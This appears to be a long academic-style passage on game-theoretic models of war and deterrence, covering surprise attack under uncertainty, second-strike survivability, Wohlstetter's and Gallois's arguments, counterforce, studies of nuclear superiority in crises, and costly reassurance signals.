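In their model, peace continues until one side attacks. V is the value of lasting peace, F the value of making a surprise attack, W the value of a war that both sides start at once, and S the value of suffering a surprise attack, with F greater than W and W greater than S. If both sides know all these values, and each knows that the other does, peace is possible as long as V is at least as high as F for both. S does not affect this condition, because neither side expects a surprise attack.

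Now suppose each side judges the value of peace with a tiny error and cannot see the other's judgement. A side that thinks peace is barely worth keeping has to worry that its rival values it slightly less and will attack. Peace is then possible only if V is greater than F for both sides and

(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂).

The left-hand side is the product of what each adversary would lose by attacking a peaceful rival. The right-hand side is the product of what each would save by attacking a rival that was also attacking. The condition applies even when the errors are vanishingly small.

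An assurance game with invented payoffs shows what the condition means for unequal sides. The winner of a war gets a prize worth 10. If the sides are equal, each wins with probability 0.8 if it achieves surprise, 0.5 if both attack at once and 0.2 if the other side surprises it. Each side does damage worth 4 if it achieves surprise, 3 if both attack at once and 2 if the other side surprises it. If one side then builds an overwhelming arsenal, it wins and does damage worth 6 in every case. Lasting peace is worth 9 to each side.

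| | Each of two equal sides | Overwhelmingly stronger side | Its weaker rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace (V) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Making a surprise attack (F) | 6 | 8 | −6 |
| Both attacking at once (W) | 2 | 7 | −6 |
| Suffering a surprise attack (S) | −2 | 6 | −6 |

Equal sides could keep the peace if they were sure of each other's judgement, because each would get 9 from peace and only 6 from attacking a peaceful rival. With a little uncertainty, they could not. Each side would lose 3 by attacking a peaceful rival but save 4 by attacking a hostile one, and the product of the two sides' losses (3 × 3) is less than the product of their savings (4 × 4).

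Peace is possible between the unequal sides despite the uncertainty. The stronger side would lose 1 by attacking a peaceful rival and save 1 by attacking a hostile one. The weaker side would lose 15 by attacking a peaceful rival and save nothing by attacking a hostile one, because it fares equally badly in any war. It therefore gains nothing by striking out of fear. The stronger side knows this and does not need to fear a surprise attack.

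The stronger side refrains from attacking only because of the damage the weaker side could do. If the weaker side had no weapons, attacking would be worth 10 to the stronger side, more than peace is worth.

| Arsenals | Without uncertainty | With slight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 10 |
| Weaker side keeps its weapons, stronger side's are overwhelming | 8 | 8 |
| Weaker side has no weapons, stronger side's are overwhelming | 10 | 10 |

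*How much lasting peace must be worth to each side for it to be possible in the example.*

Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove more general versions of these results. Without uncertainty, peace always becomes harder to sustain when the stronger side enlarges its arsenal and its rival's stays the same, because attacking becomes more rewarding. With uncertainty, overwhelming superiority can make peace possible where equal arsenals would not. The theorem gives conditions under which this happens, including a limit on how much damage weapons can do. It compares equality with overwhelming superiority, so it does not show how unequal the sides must be. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), also reports that asymmetry can help keep the peace.

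Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that when arsenals are equal and there is no uncertainty, adding the same weapons to both sides always makes peace easier to sustain, because war becomes worse for an attacker. With uncertainty, adding weapons can make peace harder to sustain if they harm the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. Peace is easiest to sustain with extremely large arsenals, provided that who strikes first then matters as little as possible. They suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

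For equal sides, they similarly find that uncertainty changes the effect of promising outside peacekeepers who will arrive late. Without uncertainty, the promise makes peace harder because it shortens the painful war that deters an attacker. With uncertainty, it can help because each side has less to fear from a surprise attack.

The model leaves out bargaining and growth, so a stronger side that doesn't fear surprise may still have reason to attack preventively. Fear may also have a different effect when war is very costly. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that expecting an attack makes a side more willing to attack only if conflict costs little and striking first gives a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting an attack makes it less willing.

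### When the number of rivals is unknown

In these models, both sides know that nobody else is involved. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations hide among the stars and destroy any other they find, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines whether the argument for striking at once still holds when a civilization, or any other party, cannot know who else is out there.

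In Dam's model, a party that wants to survive as long as possible has located a rival. It can strike the rival, cooperate with it or do neither. Other parties that it has not seen may attack it, help it or strike the rival, and they may base their choice on what the first party does.

In one example, the party knows that its rival will attack in every period after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying it. It has a 90% chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks it, and each of its own strikes has a 90% chance of destroying the rival. If no unseen party acts, on average it is alive at the start of 2.63 of the first three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.72 in favor of striking.

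But an unseen party might destroy the rival anyway, then protect the first party if it had held back or attack it if it had struck. Let m be the advantage of the best course when no unseen party acts, a the chance of surviving a period without an attack and n the number of periods after the first. Dam proves that the course remains best under every belief about the unseen parties only if the probability that one of them acts is at most

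m / [m + a(n − 1)].

In the example, this threshold is 0.445. It falls to 0.398 over six later periods and to 0.039 over two hundred. Without any assumptions about the unseen parties, it is below one half for every course. An argument for striking first based only on the known rival therefore fails if there is an even chance that someone else will act.

This does not prove that striking first is a mistake, because some beliefs still favour striking above the threshold, though others favour another course. The beliefs that set the threshold are also extreme, since they involve unseen parties that almost certainly reward restraint and punish attack. Over two hundred periods, an unseen helper able to protect the party almost perfectly would be worth far more than removing one rival.

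The same test counts against arguments for cooperation, but the case for cooperating can be stronger when a party knows its rival completely and expects no help from unseen parties. The threshold for cooperation can then approach one, while the thresholds for striking and for doing nothing stay below one half.

Dam makes an exception for a party that knows every course of action but one would destroy it. A weaker side that was certain to be destroyed unless it struck first would be in this position. Knowing that the rival will attack in every period is not enough for the exception to apply, because the attacks may fail or someone else may destroy the rival first.

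## How the ability to retaliate restrains the stronger side

A stronger side that is sure to win a war may still hold back if its rival could do it terrible harm in return. To pose this threat, the weaker side needs a second-strike capability, even if it could not win or survive the war. This is the ability to retaliate after a first strike, an attack meant to destroy its means of retaliation. With nuclear weapons, even quite a small force can have this capability, because a few surviving bombs could destroy several cities.

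When both sides have a second-strike capability, each can do the other unacceptable harm even after being attacked. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, and the Cold War name for its nuclear version is mutual assured destruction. The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if some weapons can survive the first strike and reach their targets, and if the attacker knows they exist and believes its victim would use them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to retaliate even if a first strike had killed its leaders. But it kept the system secret, so Perimeter did nothing to discourage an American attack.

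How much harm counts as unacceptable is a matter of judgement. In the late 1960s the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union if it was able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A weaker country might be able to deter a stronger one by threatening much less damage.

### What a first strike has to be worth

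A short formula shows how the chance of retaliation affects the decision to attack. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives it as a point of comparison for a race over AI, and credits Powell's earlier models of nuclear crises with the underlying logic. Let V be what the stronger side would gain by disarming its rival, and π the chance that a first strike destroys every weapon the rival has. If any survive, retaliation does damage D. Attacking costs I whatever happens, and waiting is worth 0. An attack is then worth

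πV − (1 − π)D − I,

so the stronger side attacks only if V is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

| Chance of disarming the rival (π) | Prize needed to justify a first strike (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 910 |

*Thresholds when retaliation does damage of 100 and attacking costs 1.*

A weaker side that is almost certain to lose its weapons in an attack gets little protection from them, however destructive they are. It can often gain more by hiding them better than by making them more powerful. If the probability of losing them, π, is 0.9, doubling the damage they can do raises the threshold for attack from 12 to 23, while lowering π to 0.8 instead raises it to 26.

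The formula omits any loss the stronger side suffers by waiting. If it expects to lose an amount L by waiting, because its rival is growing or may be about to attack, the threshold falls by L/π. With π = 0.9, a stronger side that expects to lose more than 11 by waiting will attack even if it gains nothing else. With π = 0.5, the expected loss must exceed 51. A second-strike capability leaves the motives for preventive and pre-emptive attack in place but increases the expected losses from acting on them. A side that is still building its weapons does not yet have this protection, so the stronger side may prefer to strike during the build-up.

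### Why survival is the hard part

In the 1950s many Western writers believed that two nuclear arsenals would deter each other automatically. The American journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the missiles to carry them, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to a madman. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate places, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack of that size.

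Spreading the bombers over more bases would not solve the problem, because the attacker could add missiles more cheaply than the defender could add bases. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while a single intercontinental missile costing about $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

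Survival is also only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force had to clear. The force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. After an attack, it has to survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. A weapon with a 55% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would have a 5% chance of clearing them all.

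Measures that help a retaliatory force survive an attack often make it harder to order or carry out the retaliation. Submarines are hard to find, but an attacker can jam their communications or destroy the centres that would send them orders. Missiles small enough to be mobile carry fewer decoys to confuse the enemy's defences. The attacker's civil defence can also sharply reduce the damage from retaliation. By Wohlstetter's estimate, five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but it would take about 60 if they had strong shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

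Wohlstetter was particularly critical of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They were within range of a very large part of the Soviet arsenal, their liquid fuel made them slow to launch, and press reports suggested that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters. Because they could deliver a first strike but would probably not survive one, he thought they were more likely to provoke an attack than to deter it. He wrote that if both sides had only such weapons, they would be like two men in a gun duel, each of whom could expect to live only by shooting first.

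The first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960, and such submarines have since become the most secure part of several countries' arsenals. Wohlstetter had recognized their advantages in surviving an attack but warned against treating any new weapon as a complete solution. His warning still applies to a weaker side that cannot afford a fleet of these submarines.

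### How many weapons a weaker side needs

If each weapon has an independent chance of getting through, having more weapons helps a great deal. When that chance is only 0.05, as in the example of the five hurdles, the chance that at least one of n weapons gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% with 10 weapons and 92% with 50. With the damage and costs used above, and counting a single successful weapon as damage of 100, the prize needed to justify a first strike is about 69 against 10 weapons and more than 1,200 against 50. On these assumptions, a weaker side can deter a much stronger one with a few dozen weapons, even though it expects to lose nearly all of them.

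In a real force, the weapons' chances of survival are linked. A single failure of warning can leave the whole force on the ground, and a single spy can reveal its location. Several missiles may be on one submarine, and all of them may have the same defective part. The attacker can also wait until several of the defender's systems are at their weakest, which Wohlstetter considered one of the greatest advantages of striking first.

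If a first strike has a 40% chance of destroying the only headquarters that can order retaliation, the chance of retaliation is at most 60%, no matter how many weapons the weaker side has.

| Weapons | Chance of retaliation if losses are independent | With a 40% chance of losing the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 24% |
| 50 | 92% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 60% |

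*Each weapon has a 5% chance of getting through if the order arrives.*

Uncertainty about whether the attacker knows where the weapons are has a similar effect, because it applies to all of them at once. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to have good or poor intelligence, and each weapon has a 1% chance of getting through if the intelligence is good and a 9% chance if it is poor. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 69%, instead of the 92% it would be if the weapons' chances were independent. Beyond a certain point, the weaker side gains more from spending on a second headquarters, or on a kind of weapon that fails for different reasons, than on more of the same.

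*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's editorial on Wohlstetter's article, gives the view of American supporters of air power. It accepts that a country should judge its deterrent by what would be left after an attack, and concludes that the force must be "overwhelming — not marginal". That conclusion does not follow if the extra weapons would be lost to the same failure as the rest.

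### Threatening a suicidal reply

A weaker side that has lost its cities cannot get them back by destroying the attacker's. Its leaders might therefore decide not to retaliate, and an attacker that expects this has less to fear. Governments try to arrange in advance for retaliation to be likely enough to deter an attack. Each British prime minister, for example, writes secret letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

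The threat of retaliation can deter an attack even when retaliation is uncertain. If the weaker side would retaliate with probability c, the expected damage in the formula falls from (1 − π)D to (1 − π)cD. With π = 0.5, even a one in ten chance of retaliation means that the prize must be worth 12, about the same as when retaliation is certain but the first strike has a 90% chance of success. An attacker would have to be very confident that the weaker side would not use its surviving weapons to ignore them.

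A threat to answer a lesser provocation, such as the seizure of a border town, with nuclear weapons is much harder to believe. The victim would be starting a war that would destroy it in order to recover something worth far less. Schelling called his solution "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can put its forces on alert or send troops into a disputed area, creating a risk that events will get out of control, without threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately. Its opponent then has to decide whether to go on sharing that risk.

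Such a crisis is a contest over which side will accept more risk. Suppose that a side which holds out gains v if its opponent gives way but suffers damage D if war breaks out first, and that giving way itself is worth 0. If war breaks out with probability r, holding out is worth (1 − r)v − rD, so the side should hold out only if r is below

v / (v + D).

If the dispute is worth 10 to the weaker side and 4 to the stronger, and each would lose 100 in a war, the weaker side will accept a risk of war of up to 9.1% and the stronger only 3.8%. The side that cares more can therefore prevail over a better-armed one, provided each can badly hurt the other and knows what is at stake for both. This may favour a weaker side defending its own territory against a distant power with less at stake. It may also tempt both sides to exaggerate how much they care, and if both do, they may keep raising the risk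 until war breaks out.

### Conflict below the nuclear level

Mutual vulnerability may make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965) that the more confident both sides are that nuclear war will not happen, the less reason they have to avoid a limited conventional war. Other scholars later named this the stability–instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir near the town of Kargil. India fought to drive them out but did not send its forces across the line.

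How much the threat of retaliation restrains the stronger side depends on how likely a small war is to grow. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 and a border attack has a 1% chance of leading to it, the expected loss from nuclear war is only 1, so the attack may look worthwhile for any gain larger than that. If the chance is 10%, the gain must be about ten times as large. The risk of escalation thus prevents small wars but also makes each one dangerous. Wohlstetter argued that a limited war between major powers would raise the chance of a general one, and so rejected the common view that little wars were likely and general war improbable. A side that was suddenly losing might decide that waiting was more dangerous than striking with everything it had.

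A few nuclear weapons may prevent a weaker side's destruction without protecting it from smaller losses. The stronger side can still use its superior army for limited aims. If the weaker side then faces defeat, it may use a nuclear weapon to force its opponent to stop. The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) call this the problem of coercive escalation. They think it will grow as nuclear weapons spread, because the United States will be more likely to fight conventional wars against nuclear-armed countries. On this argument, a conventional victory can be dangerous for the stronger side if it leaves its rival with nothing more to lose.

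### The French case for a small force

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. French strategists knew that France could never match the Soviet Union, but argued that it did not need to. General Pierre Gallois, one of the best known, held that a country's ability to retaliate only had to be proportional to what an aggressor would gain by conquering it. Because France was a smaller prize than the United States, a smaller force would be enough to protect it. French writers called this deterrence of the strong by the weak.

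Rearranging the formula for a first strike gives the damage that a country must be able to threaten:

D = (πV − I) / (1 − π).

Suppose that defeating France would be worth 20 to the Soviet Union and defeating the United States 200, and that attacking either would cost 1. If a first strike had an even chance of success, France would have to threaten damage of 18 to deter an attack, and the United States 198. But if France's weapons were easier to destroy, so that the chance of success against it, π, was 0.9, France would have to threaten 170 and would lose most of the advantage of being less valuable to defeat.

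Wohlstetter accepted that a minor power would not have to guarantee as much retaliation as the United States, but he thought its other difficulties were greater because it had less money and was closer to the enemy. He estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power at short range as at intercontinental range, with more than twice the accuracy and little warning. He criticised Gallois for resting his "simple arithmetic" on very optimistic assumptions about the ability of dispersed missile sites to withstand such an attack. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about π. France eventually did much to meet the objection by building missile submarines, the first of which went on patrol in the early 1970s.

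The French case also rested on credibility. France could have relied on the United States to retaliate on its behalf, but an American president would have had to put American cities at risk to do so. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, say that nobody has ever fully resolved the old question of whether the United States would really trade Boston for Berlin. Few people doubt that a country would retaliate for an attack meant to destroy it. A small force controlled by the country it protects may therefore deter an attack better than a large one controlled by an ally.

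France has kept its nuclear arsenal small, and in 2020 President Emmanuel Macron put it at fewer than 300 warheads. The Soviet Union never attacked France, but that is weak evidence for the theory, since France was a member of NATO and the Soviet Union may never have meant to attack it.

### Whether technology is making weapons easier to destroy

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that it is again becoming harder for nuclear weapons to survive counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's weapons instead of its cities. For most of the nuclear age, countries protected their missiles by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press contend that more accurate weapons have made silos less effective, and better sensors have made missiles harder to hide.

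The effect of accuracy on silos is easy to calculate. Let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and m the distance within which half of all warheads land. A standard approximation puts the chance that one warhead destroys the silo at

1 − 0.5^(R²/m²).

If m equals R, the chance is 50%. Halving the miss distance raises it to 94%. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, the attacker would need about eight times the explosive power. The table applies these figures to a strike in which two warheads are aimed at each silo and one warhead in ten fails.

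| | Miss distance equal to R | Miss distance half of R |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying a given silo | 70% | 98% |
| Chance of destroying all of 10 silos | 3% | 78% |
| Chance of destroying all of 100 silos | almost 0 | 8% |

With the earlier values for damage and cost, the prize needed to justify attacking the 10 silos falls from about 3,600 to 29. The 100 silos are still a strong deterrent, because even an attacker that destroys 98% of them would probably leave one or two. Better accuracy therefore threatens small arsenals far more than large ones.

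Mobile missiles rely on movement rather than hardening, but the attacker may learn where they are. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 100 warheads to cover the area. If the warheads arrive ten minutes after the sighting, it would need at least 11. Real launchers often have to keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but they can also hide in tunnels or among decoys.

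Missile defence puts a small force in more danger. A defence that stops four warheads in five would let many through in a full-scale attack, but could probably stop one or two that had survived a first strike. If each of the 10 silos held a single-warhead missile, such a defence would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 78% to 95%, and the prize needed to justify the attack would fall from 29 to 6. A stronger side may see its defence as purely protective, while its rival sees it as a way to stop whatever missiles survive a first strike.

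One reply to Lieber and Press is that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect, because an attacker will not accept even a small chance of retaliation. The chapter *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* attributes this view to optimists. In the formula, it means that D is enormous. If D is 10,000 instead of 100, a first strike with a 99% chance of success needs a prize of 102 instead of 2. The attacker's chance of success is also uncertain in ways that calculations like those above leave out. Nobody has ever launched hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, and a fault shared by many of them could leave a large part of the target intact.

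Preble and Ruiz object that plans for superiority assume other countries will not respond. A weaker side that fears for its weapons can build more of them, move them more often or prepare to launch at the first sign of attack. The last option is cheap but makes false alarms much more dangerous. Preble and Ruiz note that Lieber and Press acknowledged in 2006 that an adversary fearing an American first strike might act rashly. By 2020, according to Preble and Ruiz, Lieber and Press had moved towards arguing that maintaining nuclear advantages serves American interests.

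The disagreement is sharper over policy than over technology. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Preble and Ruiz recommend "sufficiency", a force that can survive any attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. They regard anything more as a sign of offensive intent that invites countermeasures. They argue that decades of falling nuclear risk could reverse because of the American modernization programme (which they put at $1.7 trillion and growing), President Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defence and the absence of serious arms control.

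Fetter and Glaser (2005), in *Counterforce Revisited*, take a position between these two. They accept that, under a narrow set of conditions, planning to destroy a small nuclear force in order to limit damage might be worth the dangers. But they warn the United States not to rely on this ability to support a more assertive foreign policy, because that would make nuclear war more likely.

China's behaviour fits parts of both arguments. It kept a small arsenal for decades, but by 2024 it had more than 600 warheads, according to the US Defense Department. If China expanded its arsenal because it feared the older force might not survive an attack, Lieber and Press were right that small arsenals had become less secure, and Preble and Ruiz are right that the weaker side responds. China may also have had other reasons, such as wanting more freedom to act in its own region.

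### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) argues that a larger arsenal helps a country get its way in a dispute, even if a first strike is out of the question. A country with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept a greater risk of one. In the earlier example, the stronger side would lose 100 in a war and would accept a risk of up to 3.8%. If superiority cut that loss to 40, the stronger side would accept a risk of up to 9.1%, the same as the weaker side, even though the weaker side cares more about the dispute.

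Kroenig tested whether having more warheads helps a country win a crisis, using 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which countries with nuclear weapons faced each other. The crises involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair twice, once from each side. The country with more warheads won in 14 of the 26 pairs (54%), and the country with fewer won in 4 (15%). The other outcomes were compromise, stalemate or defeat. Having more warheads was still associated with winning when he controlled for factors such as conventional strength, the stakes and whether a country had a second-strike capability.

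*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to do something, such as give up territory. Threats by nuclear-armed countries succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats by other countries about a third. After allowing for other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons did not make such threats more likely to succeed. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing what a country wants, and that using them for this purpose would do the attacker too much harm for the threat to be believable.

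The two studies ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann consider only attempts to change the existing situation, often against opponents without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig includes crises in which the better-armed side was defending what it already had. Preble and Ruiz emphasise this difference between deterring an action and compelling one, and accuse advocates of superiority of ignoring it. Nuclear weapons might help a country keep what it has without helping it take more.

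Kroenig's result also depends heavily on a few decisions about the data, according to *Survivability not Superiority*, an unpublished draft by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013). If the United States wins a crisis, the Soviet Union has by definition not won it, so the two sides' outcomes are not independent evidence. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but an error in the data grouped the 52 observations into 17 clusters instead of 26, which made the result look more certain than it was.

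Researchers usually measure that certainty with the p-value, the chance of finding a relationship at least this strong if none exists, and commonly require it to be below 0.05. Kroenig's figure was 0.003. Correcting the clusters raised it to 0.039, and a method better suited to small samples raised it to 0.072. Higgins and colleagues made these corrections without changing Kroenig's judgement of any crisis.

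They also questioned several of those judgements. France was counted as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although the data listed no French weapons. Israel was counted as one in the war of June 1967, although American intelligence believed at the time there were no nuclear weapons in the area. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlapped so much that it was unclear which country was superior in their crises of 1999 and 2001. With the clusters corrected, the effect of superiority also became statistically insignificant when Britain and France, both allies of the United States, were left out.

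Superiority may still have an effect, since a sample of 26 pairs could easily be too small to show it. The sample could also hide an effect because countries choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that governments weigh the benefits of a confrontation against its risks before they join it. A weaker side that cares little about a dispute will often give way before a crisis begins, so its concession will never appear in the data. The weaker sides that do enter a crisis are likely to be unusually determined, which may offset their opponents' advantage in weapons.

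Crises may also differ too much for a single average to mean much. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts them by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. A larger arsenal should matter more in some of these situations than in others, so studies that choose different cases will probably disagree.

It is hard to say who won the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The United States had a far larger arsenal, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles, a type Wohlstetter had criticised, from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz complain that advocates of nuclear superiority leave out such concessions. They argue from declassified records that leaders who had to make nuclear decisions saw superiority as irrelevant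 at best. Their evidence is strongest on what American presidents believed, but superiority could also work by frightening the weaker side, even if it gave the stronger side little comfort.

Higgins and colleagues found that winning was more consistently associated with an assured second-strike capability than with a larger arsenal. This fits the theory of risk-taking, because a country that knows its forces will survive has less to fear from standing firm. Higgins and colleagues urge caution about this result too, since it comes from the same 26 pairs. Many of the cases of secure forces involve the United States or the Soviet Union, which also had large armies, many allies and great wealth, any of which could have helped them win.

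## Making promises of restraint believable

A weaker side that can retaliate does not have to rely on its rival's promises. If it cannot retaliate, peace often depends on two promises. The weaker side promises not to exploit any strength it gains later, and the stronger side promises not to attack a rival that has disarmed.

Neither promise is very believable by itself. As Fearon showed, a weaker side that has grown gains by demanding more, whatever it said earlier. The stronger side faces a similar temptation as soon as its rival disarms. Suppose the weaker side has a three in ten chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the value, and it gets 0.3 per period in peace. War is worth 0.63 to the stronger side and peace 0.7, so the stronger side has no reason to attack. If the weaker side disarms and its chance of winning falls to 0.05, war becomes worth 0.855 to the stronger side.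 The stronger side will then attack unless its rival accepts 0.145 or less, which is less than half the rival's earlier share.

The stronger side may also need its rival to believe its promises of restraint. Schelling pointed out that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" carries an unspoken promise not to shoot a person who stops. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a state that expects punishment either way does better to fight than to concede first. A demand for disarmament can therefore fail because the weaker side believes the threat but doubts that it will be spared if it disarms.

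### Gestures that a hostile side would not make

A hostile side can make the same reassuring statements as a peaceful one but may be unwilling to back them with the same actions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy sides can reassure each other through gestures that require sacrifice if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

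*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each side holds back or competes over a minor matter, sees what the other did, and then chooses again over a major one. In the major matter, a peaceful side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it competes against a side that holds back, 1 if both compete and 0 if it alone holds back. For a hostile side, the 3 and the 2 are swapped. Both kinds lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the hostile kind gives up a gain by holding back when its rival does too.

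The payoffs in the minor matter are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake there. Suppose each side thinks there is a one in five chance that the other is peaceful, and treats holding back as proof of peaceful intent.

| Stakes of the minor matter (α) | Peaceful side holds back | Peaceful side competes | Hostile side holds back | Hostile side competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
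| 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

*Expected total over both rounds, depending on what the side does in the minor matter.*

When the stakes are 0.2, even a hostile side gains by holding back and exploiting its rival's trust later, so holding back does not show that a side is peaceful. When the stakes are 1.0, even a peaceful side finds holding back too risky. The two kinds behave differently only in the middle row, where a side that holds back has shown that it is peaceful.

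If t is the chance that each side gives the other of being peaceful, and t is below one half, the gesture separates the two kinds when

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t).

Such a range exists for any level of trust above zero, and Kydd concluded that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. It runs from 0.40 to 0.67 when t is 0.2, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 when t is 0.05, so two very suspicious sides would have to judge the stakes almost perfectly.

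Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As predicted, peaceful pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so a gesture made at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was peaceful. But trust mattered more than Kydd's theory implies. When players knew that an opponent had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

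Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, which a government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do. But such gestures do not persuade everyone equally. *Price of Peace* (2020) surveyed Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds.

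### Good behaviour by a side that is still weak

Kydd's model leaves out changes in power, which make a weaker side's good behaviour harder to interpret. A weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate until it is strong. Yoder cites China in the early 2000s, when some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated, because cooperation let its economy keep growing without opposition. Restraint by a stronger state is better evidence of peaceful aims, because that state could have acted otherwise.

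Peaceful states may also avoid the gestures that would reassure a rival. A country that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to all its neighbours, and a country that supports the existing order may still let a richer one pay for it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to tell whether a protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy.

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, suggests that the stronger side can learn more from a weaker rival's cooperation by hedging, which means limiting the rival's growth somewhat however well the rival behaves. A hostile rival then has less to gain by pretending to be peaceful, so it is more likely to reveal its aims while it is still weak.

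Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker side is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. A hostile side can seize something now, but this reveals its aims, and the stronger side then stops its growth completely. The value of what it could seize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. If it behaves well instead, it grows freely and takes 0.5 from the stronger side later. A hostile side therefore pretends to be peaceful whenever it could seize less than 0.5 now, which is true of five in six hostile sides. After seeing good behaviour, the stronger side still thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival is hostile, so it expects to lose about 0.23 by leaving the rival alone. If it would lose only 0.2 by attacking, attacking is better.

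Now suppose the stronger side imposes restrictions. It loses 0.08 by doing so, but a hostile rival could later take only 0.3. Only half of hostile rivals still pretend, so after seeing good behaviour the stronger side puts the chance of hostility at one in three. It then expects to lose 0.18 by continuing with the restrictions, which is less than it would lose by attacking. Without this new information, it would still have put the chance at 45%, expected to lose about 0.22, and attacked.

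The restrictions have to apply whatever the weaker side does. If the stronger side promised to lift them as a reward for good behaviour, more hostile sides would go back to pretending. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies the same tension in foreign policy generally, between encouraging cooperation now and building trust in the long run.

In Yoder's model, hedging prevents preventive war even when the expected power shift is large, as long as the stronger side is unsure whether the two sides' aims conflict. Once it knows they conflict, it can learn nothing more from good behaviour, and the two sides again face the bargaining problem that Fearon and Powell described. For hedging to work, the restrictions must leave the stronger side better off than war would, and some hostile sides must have something worth seizing now. In the example, if no hostile side could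 seize more than 0.3, they would all keep pretending.

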